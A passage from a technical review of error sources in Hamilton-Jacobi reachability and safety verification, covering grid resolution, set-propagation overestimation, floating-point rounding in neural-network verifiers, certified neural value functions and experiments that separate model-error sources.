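With $q = 1$ this is 0.30, but with $q = 1/2$ it is about 0.215. The slower rate matters because theory guarantees it for monotone schemes, in which raising a stored value never lowers the next result. Tabbara and colleagues cite a theorem by Crandall and Lions that limits the error of these schemes to a constant times the square root of the time step. Making that limit ten times smaller would require a time step a hundred times shorter and a correspondingly finer grid. The theorem does not cover WENO5 because it is not monotone.

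A third grid, with the spacing halved again, would help to determine the rate. The value should be 0.330 if $q = 1$ and about 0.318 if $q = 1/2$, but a small irregularity could hide the difference. Several grids can also agree because they all miss the same narrow obstacle.

Refinement studies still provide useful evidence. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (2025) compares two formulations that should produce the same set. As the grid grew from 50 to 300 nodes per axis, the largest gap between their boundaries fell to 0.0017 in normalised units, less than the grid spacing. But both sets came from grid calculations, so they could share an error.

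Weekly and Bayen's accuracy check has the same limitation. Their program agrees with an established solver on eight test problems, and it reproduces an earlier solution of the two-aircraft problem to within 0.04% of its cell count. These matches are good evidence that the program is correct, but the established solver uses almost the same scheme, so it would make much the same grid error.

### The cost of a finer grid

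The memory and computation that grid methods need grow exponentially with the number of dimensions because the number of nodes does. The figures in the table are for 100 nodes along each axis and four bytes per value.

| State variables | Nodes | Memory for one copy of the values |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 million | 4 MB |
| 4 | 100 million | 400 MB |
| 5 | 10 billion | 40 GB |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 4 TB |

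In a problem with six variables, halving the grid spacing multiplies the number of nodes by 64. It also halves the longest allowed time step, so the amount of computation increases 128-fold.

Analysts therefore use fewer nodes on some axes. A five-variable example in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) uses 122, 82, 72, 13 and 17 nodes, or about 159 million grid points. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) gives the usual computing time as seconds to minutes. Weekly and Bayen solve a four-variable pursuit problem much faster, in 16 milliseconds on a workstation graphics processor, but with only 31 nodes per axis.

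### Grid calculations with a guaranteed direction of error

Engineers can subtract a safety margin from the computed values. *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) suggests a margin that depends on the grid density and on how fast the relevant function can change between nodes. The paper also describes a sufficiently fine grid as an assumption of every reachability method of this type.

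Tabbara and colleagues instead calculate bounds for systems that move in discrete time steps. They treat each grid cell as a set of states. They simulate one step from the cell's centre, then enlarge the result to cover every other starting point in the cell. They base the enlargement on a known limit on how fast the law of motion can separate two nearby states. They use a second limit, on how fast $\ell$ can change, to bound the lowest and highest values it could take within each cell.

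For the raft with one-second steps, the cell from −1.5 to −0.5 m moves to the cell from −0.5 to 0.5 m. The value at the centre is −0.2 and varies by at most 0.5 within the cell, so it lies between −0.7 and 0.3. Because this range includes zero, the cell may contain both safe and unsafe states. The algorithm splits such cells and repeats the calculation. It counts a cell as safe only if the lower bound is positive, so the result is cautious on any grid. Tabbara and colleagues tested it on systems with up to five state variables, but even with splitting, the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables.

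### How set propagation overestimates

Set propagation introduces several approximations, each of which adds states to the set and never removes any.

One approximation replaces a curved law of motion with a straight line plus a remainder. Suppose air drag slows the braking vehicle by a further $0.01v^2$. Near 10 m/s, the straight-line approximation is $1 + 0.2(v-10)$, and the remainder is $0.01(v-10)^2$. The remainder is at most 0.0004 m/s² if the speed is uncertain by 0.2 m/s, but it can reach 0.01 m/s², 25 times as much, if the speed is uncertain by 1 m/s. Splitting a large set into smaller ones therefore reduces the overestimate but requires more calculations.

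The solver must also cover the time between steps. Without drag, a vehicle braking at 5 m/s² for half a second comes up to 0.16 m closer to the wall than linear interpolation between its starting and final positions predicts. One way to enclose the whole motion is to guess a range and check it. With drag, if the initial speed is between 9.8 and 10.2 m/s, a first guess for the whole step might be 7 to 10.2 m/s. The deceleration at these speeds is at most 6.04 m/s², so the speed could fall to 6.78 m/s, and the guessed range is too narrow. A second guess of 6.7 to 10.2 m/s passes the same test, which proves that the speed stays within that range.

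Simplifying the shape to limit the number of generators adds a further overestimate. In the earlier zonotope example, the set after one step had three generators and an area of 0.62. The surrounding box needs only two generators, but its area is 0.75, or 21% more.

Repeated simplification causes the *wrapping effect*. Suppose the motion rotates a square by 45° per step, and the solver encloses it in an upright box each time. Every enclosure makes the sides $\sqrt{2}$ times as long. After eight steps the exact set is the original square again, but the computed box has sides 16 times as long. Shorter steps make this worse, because they require more enclosures. If each step rotates the square by 1°, the sides are about 480 times as long after a full turn. A zonotope can rotate with the square, so it avoids this growth until the solver has to simplify it.

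If a neural network is part of the system, the solver must also enclose its output. Suppose one neuron computes $\max(x,0)$ and another computes $\max(-x,0)$, for $x$ between −1 and 1. Each output lies between 0 and 1, so adding the separate ranges gives 0 to 2. The true sum is $|x|$, which never exceeds 1, because the two neurons cannot both be at their maximum. Straight-line bounds avoid this overestimate by keeping each output's dependence on $x$. The first output is at most $0.5x + 0.5$ and the second at most $-0.5x + 0.5$, and these bounds sum to 1. CROWN, a widely used method for analysing networks, constructs bounds of this type by working backwards through the layers.

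### A current example with neural dynamics and controllers

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (Shen and Chou, 2026) combines these techniques in a program called DiffReach. DiffReach represents each set by a Taylor model, a polynomial plus an interval that covers everything the polynomial leaves out. It alternates between enclosing the controller's output with CROWN and propagating the motion until the next command. It passes straight-line bounds between the two stages, which preserves relationships between variables that a box would lose.

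DiffReach uses only linear polynomials or polynomials with a limited set of quadratic terms, to keep the calculation fast on a graphics processor. For a group of six quadrotors with 72 state variables in total, it computed 100 steps of 0.02 seconds in about 0.2 seconds. Its sets were on average 1.37 times as wide in the position variables as those from 100,000 simulated runs. Simulation can miss extreme states, so the true overestimate is probably smaller.

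A robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables was harder. The table gives the range of possible positions of the arm's tip.

| Calculation | Horizontal width | Vertical width | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 simulated runs | 0.48 | 0.63 | 1.09 s |
| DiffReach | 0.84 | 1.23 | 0.05 s |
| DiffReach, initial set split into 64 parts | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.12 s |
| DiffReach, initial set split into 512 parts | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.39 s |

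Even with 512 parts, the computed ranges are about 1.5 times as wide as the simulated ones. How much splitting helps depends on the problem. In another test, splitting the initial set into eight parts reduced the volume from 91.9 to 27.6 and increased the time from 2 to 5 milliseconds.

Overestimates also accumulate over time. For a quadrotor with a neural controller, the median computed volume was 1.9 times the simulated volume over the standard horizon and 18.6 times over a horizon five times as long. These medians exclude the 42% of runs in which the computed set became infinitely large. Splitting reduced that share to 24% and the ratio to 6.2. An infinite set is useless for planning, although it does not falsely certify anything.

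The guarantee applies to the learned model, so model error still needs its own allowance. Shen and Chou do not discuss rounding.

### Rounding

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, with about 7 significant digits in single precision and 16 in double. In grid solvers, the resulting rounding error is often small compared with the grid spacing. Weekly and Bayen found that single precision made their solver 21 to 33 times faster than double precision and moved the tube's boundary by less than one grid cell.

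Rounding matters more in set propagation, where even a tiny error in the wrong direction invalidates the proof. *Interval arithmetic* prevents this by storing a lower and an upper limit for each number, rounding the first down and the second up. With three digits, for example, a third becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334. *Validated integrators* combine this outward rounding with a check like the one on the vehicle's speed, so their enclosures contain the exact solution despite rounding errors.

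A neural network also rounds its numbers when it runs on the machine, which is a separate problem. The order of operations can change the result. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show that in double precision, with results rounded down, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 0, whereas $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. Different processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues for verifying the program that runs rather than an idealised network.

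Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. They took image classifiers that a verifier had declared robust, meaning that small changes to an image would not alter its label. They adjusted the brightness of ordinary images to find inputs that only just passed the verifier, then searched for small changes that altered the label, using five implementations of each network on CPUs and GPUs. They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) later reported such failures for unaltered test images.

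Szász and colleagues proved that bounds computed for the idealised network may not always contain the deployed network's output. Interval arithmetic is reliable if it follows the deployed network's precision, rounding rules and order of operations, but it can fail if the order is unknown or varies. They also modified a network to have 98.11% accuracy at one precision and 0.11% at another. All ten verifier configurations they tested, including two based on zonotopes, missed the change.

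The danger seems much smaller for networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested three such classifiers against a certifier that uses exact arithmetic. He found false certificates only for image changes of about $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-6}$, whereas the standard tests allow changes of 0.14 to 0.3. A search at those sizes found none. When he altered the weights of a digit classifier to magnify its rounding errors, 24 of its 9,549 certified images failed at the standard size.

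Murray's certifier adds a bound on the deployed network's rounding error. In single precision, this bound reduced the share of test images that were both correctly classified and certified from 95.40% to 95.31% for the digit classifier, and from 35.95% to 27.52% for a harder set of colour photographs. In double precision, it did not reduce either share. Many other tools include no such bound. Murray lists the reachability tools CORA and NNV among those that assume exact arithmetic throughout.

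These experiments concern classifiers, but a controller needs the same kind of bound. If rounding can change the braking command by at most 0.001 m/s², the analyst widens the range of possible commands by that amount, which adds 2 mm to the stopping distance from 10 m/s. The bound may no longer hold if engineers move the controller to another processor or update its software library. Jia and Rinard suggest avoiding this dependence by restricting the network's weights and internal values to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the steps are large enough relative to the possible rounding errors, rounding each result to the nearest allowed value removes the errors completely.

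## Approximation error in neural value functions

On a grid with 100 nodes per axis, a value function of six state variables takes up about 4 TB. For larger systems, engineers often store the value function in a neural network, which takes a state and a time as inputs and returns a value. With six state variables and two hidden layers of 40 neurons, the network has about 2,000 adjustable numbers. A seventh variable adds 40 more but makes the grid 100 times as large. However, a network that small may fit a complicated value function badly, and training does not measure the numerical error in each value, which is its difference from the exact one.

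### How DeepReach trains a network

DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, needs no solved examples. It trains the network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality directly:

1. The program picks random states and times.
2. It computes the network's derivatives at those points and uses them to evaluate the Hamiltonian $H$.
3. It measures how far the network is from satisfying the inequality, and how far its values at the final time $T$ are from $\ell$.
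4. It adjusts the network to reduce the average of these errors, then repeats the process with new points.

*Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) writes the quantity to minimise as

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\Big\{\frac{\partial V_\theta}{\partial t} + H,\; \ell - V_\theta\Big\}^2\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(V_\theta(x,T) - \ell(x)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $V_\theta$ is the network, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the random points and $\lambda$ balances the two terms. The expression inside the first square is the *equation residual*. It has nothing to do with the residuals of earlier sections, which compare measured motion with a model.

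Step 2 is fast only if a formula gives the best control and the worst disturbance. For the braking vehicle, the best control is full braking wherever a lower speed raises the value, and no braking elsewhere. Most neural methods assume that such a formula exists.

Training usually starts at the final time, where the value is $\ell$, and gradually extends to earlier times. The networks often use sine activation functions, which give them smooth derivatives.

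### Why a small average loss is not enough

Suppose a drone will reach a wall in one second and can move sideways at up to 1 m/s. The wall has a gap, but the gap is too narrow by 0.3 m on each side. If the drone arrives at a distance $|y|$ from the centre line, its margin is $-0.3 - |y|$, so it always crashes. Only the moment of arrival counts here, so the equation reduces to

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \Big|\frac{\partial V}{\partial y}\Big| = 0.$$

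The function $-0.3 - |y| + (T-t)$ has the right values at the final time and satisfies this equation everywhere except on the centre line. With one second left, it gives a drone on the centre line a margin of +0.7 m. The function adds a metre for the sideways movement available in that second, but a drone already on the centre line cannot improve its margin by moving.

A network with smooth neurons would round off the kink at the centre line. Suppose the rounding affects a strip 2 cm wide and the training points cover 4 m. The equation residual reaches 1 m/s in the middle of the strip, but the strip contains only 0.5% of the points, so the average squared residual is about 0.0017. This looks like a successful fit, yet the value is wrong by a metre and has the wrong sign.

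*Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) shows that if a network fits the equation everywhere except at kinks, its errors at the kinks are optimistic.

To reduce the largest errors, Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues add 10% of the largest loss in each batch of points to the average loss while the time horizon is growing, and 30% in the final stage of training. This helps, but a batch may still contain no points from the region where the error is largest.

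### From the equation residual to the value error

A bound on the residual at every state and time does give a bound on the value. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues use an alternative form of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs condition, in which the equation residual is

$$r = \frac{\partial V_\theta}{\partial t} + \min\{0, H\}.$$

Suppose the network differs from $\ell$ by at most $\varepsilon_1$ at the final time, and $|r|$ is at most $\varepsilon_2$ everywhere. The dangerous error is an overestimate of the value, which can be bounded in three steps.

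1. Start at state $x$ at time $t$, and always apply the control that is best according to the network. Whatever the disturbance does within $\mathcal{D}$, the network's value along the trajectory changes at a rate of at least $\partial V_\theta/\partial t + H$. This is at least $r$, and therefore at least $-\varepsilon_2$. By a later time $\tau$, the value has fallen by at most $\varepsilon_2(\tau - t)$.
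2. Now keep the state fixed at $\xi(\tau)$, its position at time $\tau$, and change only the time input from $\tau$ to $T$. Because $\min\{0,H\}$ is never positive, $\partial V_\theta/\partial t$ is at least $-\varepsilon_2$. The value falls by at most another $\varepsilon_2(T-\tau)$.
3. At the final time, the network's value exceeds $\ell$ by at most $\varepsilon_1$.

Adding these limits gives

$$\ell\big(\xi(\tau)\big) \ge V_\theta(x,t) - \varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2(T-t)$$

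at every time $\tau$ up to $T$. The closest approach to failure is therefore no smaller than the right-hand side. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues prove the bound in both directions by comparing the network with two altered games, in which the measured distance grows or shrinks by $\varepsilon_2$ every second:

$$|V_\theta(x,t) - V(x,t)| \le \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2\,(T-t)$$

An engineer can count a state as safe if the network's value exceeds this bound. Step 1 uses the network's own control, so a filter can apply that control without knowing the exact one.

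The bound cannot be much tighter in general. In the drone example, $\varepsilon_1$ is 0.005 m and $\varepsilon_2$ is 1 m/s, so with one second left the bound is 1.005 m, while the actual error on the centre line is 0.995 m. But when only a few states have large residuals, most trajectories never pass through them, and the bound is far too conservative.

The three steps also show that errors of one sign are harmless. If $r$ is never negative and the final values never exceed $\ell$, the network's value is never too high and needs no deduction. Such a function is called a subsolution. *ConDR* (2026) trains a network towards a subsolution, so that the computed unsafe region contains the real one. Training encourages this condition only at the sampled points, so a proof still requires checking the whole region.

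### Trajectories that leave the checked region

No program can check an unlimited state space, so in practice the bound on $r$ holds only in a chosen region. Step 1 fails as soon as the trajectory leaves that region.

The raft from the previous section drifts to the right at 1 m/s towards a post at $x = 0$, and it fails if it comes within 0.2 m of the post. Suppose the region runs from $x = -3$ to $x = -1$ m and two seconds remain. The value function of a different raft, which stops at $x = -1$, satisfies the equation throughout this region, apart from a kink that smoothing removes. At $x = -1.5$ this function gives a value of 0.8 m. The real raft leaves the region after half a second, comes within 0.2 m of the post 0.8 seconds later and then hits it, so its true value is −0.2 m. No check inside the region could reveal the error, because the post is outside it.

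One remedy is to prove that trajectories cannot leave the region. Another is to rely on the bound only at states from which the system cannot reach the edge in the time remaining. With two seconds left, this rules out every state within 2 m of the right-hand edge, which here is the whole region. A third is to treat the edge as part of the failure set, which is safe but shrinks the safe set. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues state their bound for a checked region without any such condition, so users need to add one.

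### Certified Approximate Reachability

Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues use a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver to prove that the residual is small everywhere. An SMT solver is a program that either finds values that satisfy a formula or proves that none exist. The researchers write the network and its derivatives as one long formula and use the solver to search for a state and time at which an error exceeds its limit.

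If the solver finds such a counterexample, they train the network further, with 10% of the new points close to the counterexample, and run the solver again. If the solver proves that there is none, the limits hold throughout the region. The solver, dReal, works to a small tolerance, so it may report a point that only nearly violates the limits, but its proofs that no counterexample exists are reliable.

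Their example is the double integrator, a point that moves along a line and whose acceleration is the control. Its state variables are position and speed. The task is to find every state the system can reach in one second from a disc of starting states. Unlike in the safety problems above, a value of zero or less here means the system can reach the state. The network has one hidden layer of 16 neurons. In the table, $\varepsilon$ is the total error allowed over the full second, of which 95% comes from the equation residual and 5% from the final condition.

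| Allowed error $\varepsilon$ | Training before the check | Time for the check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 837 s | 1,367 s | Certified |
| 0.27 | None | 22 s | Counterexample |
| 0.27 | 181 s | 2,735 s | Certified |
| 0.243 | None | 5,537 s | Certified |
| 0.2187 | None | 237 s | Counterexample |

After the last counterexample, further training could not bring the loss below 0.2187 even at the sampled points, so the final result uses 0.243. The whole process took about three hours.

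An error of 0.243 is large for this problem. The value at the start is $x_1^2 + x_2^2 - R^2$, where $x_1$ is the position, $x_2$ is the speed and $R$ is the radius of the starting disc. The paper's text gives $R^2$ as 0.5, so the value at the centre of the disc is −0.5, and the error is about half that size. Adding 0.243 to $R^2$ would increase the disc's radius from 0.71 to 0.86 and its area by 49%.

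The caption of the paper's plot gives the radius as 0.25 instead. For a disc of that size, the same error would more than double the radius and make the area nearly five times as large. Also, no state would be certainly reachable, because no value would be as low as −0.243.

Greater accuracy also takes longer to verify. Each successful 10% reduction in $\varepsilon$ doubled the time for the check. If that continued, a single check at half the error of 0.243 would take about six days for a system with two state variables. Halving the error would probably also require a larger network, which would give the solver a longer formula. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues acknowledge that dReal limits the size of the network in practice. They suggest estimating the largest residual from samples instead, which is faster but is not a proof. Other methods estimate a safety margin from sampled rollouts.

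### Value functions from reinforcement learning

DeepReach needs a formula for the law of motion. Reinforcement learning can instead fit a value function to recorded or simulated motion, by repeatedly comparing the value at one state with the value at the next. To make these updates converge, researchers usually add a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, which gives later events less weight. For a fixed controller, a common form is

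$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(x) + \gamma \min\{\ell(x), V(x')\},$$

where $x'$ is the next state. This changes the safe set. If the system is now 5 m from failure, the next value is −0.2 m and $\gamma$ is 0.95, the formula gives +0.06 m to a state from which the system will fail. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, note that the discounted safe set is too large even if the network fits the equation perfectly.

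*Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026) uses a different value that keeps the correct sign. The system incurs a negative cost inside a target set and zero cost elsewhere, and the control minimises the discounted total. The total is negative if the system can reach the target and zero if it cannot.

They give two ways to bound the error of a learned value. The *Bellman route* compares the value at each state with the cost of one time step plus $\gamma$ times the value at the next state. If the two sides differ by at most $\varsigma$ everywhere, the largest value error $E$ satisfies $E \le \varsigma + \gamma E$, because each state inherits at most a fraction $\gamma$ of the error at the next one. Rearranging gives

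$$E \le \frac{\varsigma}{1-\gamma}.$$

The *equation route* bounds the residual of the corresponding differential equation. If this is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{pde}}$, the error in the starting condition is at most $\varepsilon_0$ and the discount rate is $\lambda$, then

$$E \le \max\Big\{\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{pde}}}{\lambda},\; \varepsilon_0\Big\}.$$

Neither bound grows with the time horizon, because discounting reduces the effect of later errors, but both become too loose to be useful as discounting weakens. With the experiment's time step of 0.05 seconds and discount rate of 1 per second, $\gamma$ is 0.951 and the Bellman route multiplies the one-step error by about 20. The resulting bound is not much worse than the one from the equation route, because the one-step error is roughly the equation residual multiplied by the time step.

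*Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026) also derives bounds on the value error from equation residuals, for control problems where the value is an accumulated cost.

The experiment again uses a double integrator, this time without disturbance, and a network with two hidden layers of 40 neurons. Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues used dReal to prove that the network's residual in the value function's equation is at most 0.1 for positions and velocities between −2.5 and 2.5. They do not report how long the check took. The network differed from a grid solution by about 0.01, mostly near the states where the best control switches direction, so it is probably more accurate than the certificate shows.

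The lowest possible value in this problem is −0.5, so an error of 0.1 is a fifth of the full range. Only states with a learned value below −0.1 can be guaranteed to reach the target. Even if the network were exact, this threshold would exclude every state that needs more than about 1.6 seconds to get there.

More seriously for safety, the method can never show that a system *cannot* reach the target, however accurate the network is. Showing this would require a learned value above the error bound $E$. The true value is never above zero, so a learned value within $E$ of it is never above $E$. For example, the method can show that a robot will be able to reach its charging station, but not that it will avoid a cliff.

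A trajectory that starts on the edge of the checked square, at position 2.5 with positive speed, leaves the square immediately. Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues require trajectories to stay in the region for the Bellman route but not for the equation route, which the experiment uses. Without some condition at the edge, the proof covers the residual but not the value error.

### Certifying the set without the value error

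A value function can be inaccurate almost everywhere and still give the right safe set, because the set depends only on the sign of the value. If a network returned twice the true value for the braking vehicle, its error would be 10 m at a state with a true value of 10 m, but every sign would be correct. Some methods therefore check the set directly.

Yang and colleagues assume a fixed controller and a model that moves in discrete time steps without disturbances. In the sign convention used here, they check two properties:

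- no state with a positive value is in the failure set;
- from every state with a positive value, the next state also has a positive value.

Together these guarantee that the system never fails if it starts at a state with a positive value. The networks consist of linear pieces, so Yang and colleagues can write the search for a counterexample as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each run of this exact search finds only one counterexample, so they first remove most counterexamples with a faster search that follows the networks' gradients.

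Retraining on counterexamples tends to shrink the safe set, sometimes until it is empty, and an empty set passes both checks but is useless. To counter this, the training raises the value of states that are outside the set but enter it in one step without failing, because adding such a state keeps the set valid.

The method produced verified sets for all nine test problems, which have between two and six state variables and include a robot arm and a robot dog. The method is not guaranteed to succeed, and checking even a fairly small network for a system with four state variables can take more than two hours. The verified set may also be smaller than the largest safe set for the controller.

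Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, certify a small neighbourhood around one state at a time. Their task is to reach a target without failing on the way, despite bounded disturbances. They first simulate the learned controller from the chosen state without disturbances and record its commands. They then calculate how far the real trajectory could depart from the simulated one under the same commands. If the start is uncertain by $\varepsilon_x$ and each disturbance is at most $\varepsilon_d$, the distance after $k$ steps is at most

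$$L_x^k\,\varepsilon_x + L_d\,\varepsilon_d \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} L_x^j,$$

where $L_x$ and $L_d$ limit how strongly one step can magnify a difference in the state and a disturbance. The neighbourhood passes if every state within this distance of the simulated trajectory avoids failure until the target is certain. The error of the value network does not matter, because the check uses only the controller's commands.

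This bound can grow quickly. If $L_x$ is 1.1, an initial uncertainty of 0.1 becomes 0.42 after 15 steps and 1.74 after 30, even without disturbances. The calculation keeps the commands fixed, whereas a real controller would correct some of these deviations. Li and colleagues also offer a slower check that solves several convex optimisation problems and can give tighter limits.

They tested the method on a race between two drones, with 12 state variables in total, and on a simulated motorway manoeuvre with 10. Both checks ran at about 10 states per second, over 15 steps for the drones and 30 for the motorway. The table shows how often the learned controller succeeded in simulations with random disturbances.

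| Starting states | Drone race | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the learned set | 88.9% | 99.2% |
| In the set certified by the slower check | 100% | 100% |

The learned set for the drones was unreliable. About one start in nine failed (first row), even though the disturbances were random rather than worst-case. Certification removed these failures, but only in the part of the set that passed.

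### What the certificates take as given

All of these results take the model and the disturbance set as given. Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues need a formula for the motion for their solver, even though reinforcement learning may not need one. Yang and colleagues fitted a neural network to the motion of the robot dog under its controller, so their proof for the dog concerns that network. Li and colleagues assume that the other drone's unpredictable acceleration never exceeds 0.1 m/s².

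In flight tests from 50 certified starting states, the drone overtook its rival every time, excluding a few crashes that Li and colleagues attributed to low batteries or motion-tracking failures. Excluding these crashes is reasonable when testing the certificate, which covers neither problem. For someone operating the drone, however, a weak battery is a model error that even a perfect value network would not correct.

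## Experiments that separate the sources

When a machine comes closer to failure than its value function predicted, engineers need to know the cause before they can choose between more data, a better sensor and more computing. But they usually have only a residual, which adds together the errors from all the sources. Canuto, Acuna-Bravo and colleagues (2011), in *Embedded Model Control approach to robust control*, make it a principle of control design that the gap between the machine's output and the model's is the only available measure of everything the model gets wrong.

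### One residual, many explanations

Suppose a driver commands 5 m/s² and the vehicle slows at 4 m/s². Let $g$ be the fraction of braking lost to wear and $s$ the deceleration lost to a downhill slope. The stop gives one equation with two unknowns:

$$5g + s = 1$$

Every pair of values that satisfies it fits the measurement exactly. The explanations differ only in what they predict for other commands.

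| Explanation | Commanded 5 m/s² | Commanded 3 m/s² | Stopping distance from 10 m/s at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% gain loss, level road | 4.0 m/s² | 2.4 m/s² | 20.8 m |
| 10% gain loss, slope costing 0.5 m/s² | 4.0 m/s² | 2.2 m/s² | 22.7 m |
| Sound brakes, slope costing 1.0 m/s² | 4.0 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² | 25.0 m |

A thousand hard stops on the same road would measure the total loss of 1 m/s² very precisely, but they would not show how that loss splits between its sources. Statisticians call such a split *nonidentifiable*. The problem is harder if the model error can be any function of the state and control. O'Hagan (2016) points out in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* that for any value of a model's parameter, there is an error function that makes the corrected model match reality perfectly.

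To break the tie, engineers need an experiment in which the explanations predict different results.

### Repeating the same run

Repeated runs separate what recurs from what varies. Let $r_{ij}$ be the residual in repeat $j$ at setting $i$, where a setting is a particular state and control. If there are $k$ settings with $n$ repeats each, the scatter within settings and the scatter between their averages are

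$$s_{\text{within}}^2 = \frac{1}{k(n-1)}\sum_{i,j}(r_{ij}-\bar r_i)^2, \qquad s_{\text{between}}^2 = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_i(\bar r_i-\bar r)^2.$$

Here $\bar r_i$ is the average at setting $i$ and $\bar r$ is the overall average. The scatter within settings comes from disturbances and sensor noise. An average of $n$ runs still contains some of that scatter, so the variance of the repeatable part is about $s_{\text{between}}^2 - s_{\text{within}}^2/n$.

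Suppose a test driver makes ten stops at each of three commands, 1, 3 and 5 m/s², on roads that slope up as often as down. The average residuals are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 m/s², and the standard deviation at each command is 0.2 m/s². The variance within each command and the variance of the three averages are both 0.04. Scatter between stops contributes 0.04/10 = 0.004 to the variance of the averages. Subtracting it leaves 0.036, so the repeatable part has a standard deviation of 0.19 m/s². The repeatable residual also grows by 0.1 m/s² for each 1 m/s² of command, as a 10% loss of gain would produce.

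The calculation misses any disturbance that is the same in every test. For example, neither variance would change if every road had sloped 5% further downhill. The calculation also doesn't separate disturbances from sensor noise. Readings from a parked vehicle can help, because its true acceleration is zero and any variation in the readings is noise, although the noise may be greater when the vehicle is moving.

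*Discussion*, part of the documentation for the statistical software package mogp-emulator, describes a spot-welding example with ten repeats at each of 12 settings. It concludes that these repeats are enough to estimate both the four parameters of the model-error description and the variance of the measurement error quite precisely.

### Varying the command and the conditions

If the brakes respond in proportion to the command, the measured deceleration in stop $i$ is $a_i = b u_i - s + z_i$, where $b = 1-g$ is the brake gain and $z_i$ is scatter. Linear regression estimates both unknowns:

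$$\hat b = \frac{\sum_i (u_i-\bar u)(a_i-\bar a)}{\sum_i (u_i-\bar u)^2}, \qquad \hat s = \hat b\,\bar u - \bar a$$

The standard deviation of the estimated gain $\hat b$ is the standard deviation of the scatter divided by $\sqrt{\sum_i (u_i-\bar u)^2}$, so widely spaced commands give a more precise estimate. If the scatter is 0.1 m/s², one stop at 5 m/s² and one at 3 m/s² give a standard deviation of 0.07, which is too large to tell a gain of 0.8 from 0.9. Four stops at each command reduce this to 0.035, as does a single pair at 5 and 1 m/s². Coasting is better still, because the brakes have no effect and the measurement gives the road's slope directly.

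The regression gives wrong answers if the road's slope varies with the command. Suppose the brakes have lost 10% of their gain, and the driver brakes gently on a level road and hard on a downhill one. The deceleration is 2.7 m/s² at a command of 3 on the level road and 4.0 m/s² at a command of 5 on the hill. The regression gives a gain of 0.65 and an uphill slope that adds 0.75 m/s², but the true gain is 0.9 and neither road slopes uphill. Using every command on every road, in random order, avoids this error.

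Brakes whose deceleration isn't proportional to the command cause a similar mistake. If a command $u$ produces a deceleration of $u - 0.04u^2$ on a level road, commands of 3 and 5 m/s² produce 2.64 and 4.0 m/s². A straight line through these points wrongly implies that the brakes have lost 32% of their gain and that an uphill slope adds 0.6 m/s². A line fits any two points exactly, so these two stops can't reveal the error. A third stop with a command of 1 m/s² would reveal it, because the line predicts 1.28 m/s² and the brakes deliver 0.96 m/s².

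Canuto and colleagues also separate errors that depend on the command from those that do not. In their satellite example, the moment of inertia is uncertain by 20%, which alters the effect of every commanded torque, whereas drag and gravity act regardless of the command. They warn that command-dependent errors can make the system unstable. A controller that mistakes the effect of its own commands for an outside disturbance will respond with further commands, which produce further errors.

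Changing the road while keeping the command fixed reveals only the differences between slopes. If a vehicle commanded to brake at 5.0 m/s² slows at 4.0 m/s² on one road and 4.5 m/s² on another, the effects of the two slopes differ by 0.5 m/s². The brakes may have lost 10%, with the second road level, or 20%, with the first road level. Testing more roads, or more vehicles on the same roads, doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because adding a constant to every slope effect and subtracting it from every brake loss changes no prediction. Testing on a road known to be level does resolve it, as does repeating a run in the opposite direction, where the slope that reduced the braking now adds to it. With a 10% loss and a slope effect of 0.5 m/s², the two directions give 4.0 and 5.0 m/s², and the slope cancels in their average of 4.5 m/s², leaving only the brake loss. With a 20% loss on a level road,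 both directions give 4.0 m/s².

Experiments can also combine data from several similar machines. *Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes* (2022) simulates ten systems, each with its own value of a physical parameter, and fits them with the same simplified model. Giving all ten a common error function reduced the uncertainty in the parameters by 54% on average. The looser assumption that the error functions and parameters are related but not identical reduced it by 70%. The benefit depends on the machines having related errors.

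### Changing the numerical step

Numerical error can enter the residual before anyone solves a safety problem, because engineers usually calculate acceleration from differences between speed readings. Suppose each reading has noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 m/s, and the deceleration rises by 1 m/s² every second as the brakes engage. The table shows the errors when engineers estimate the deceleration at the start of a time step from the change in speed over that step.

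| Time step | Error from noise (standard deviation) | Error from averaging over the step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.28 m/s² | 0.05 m/s² |
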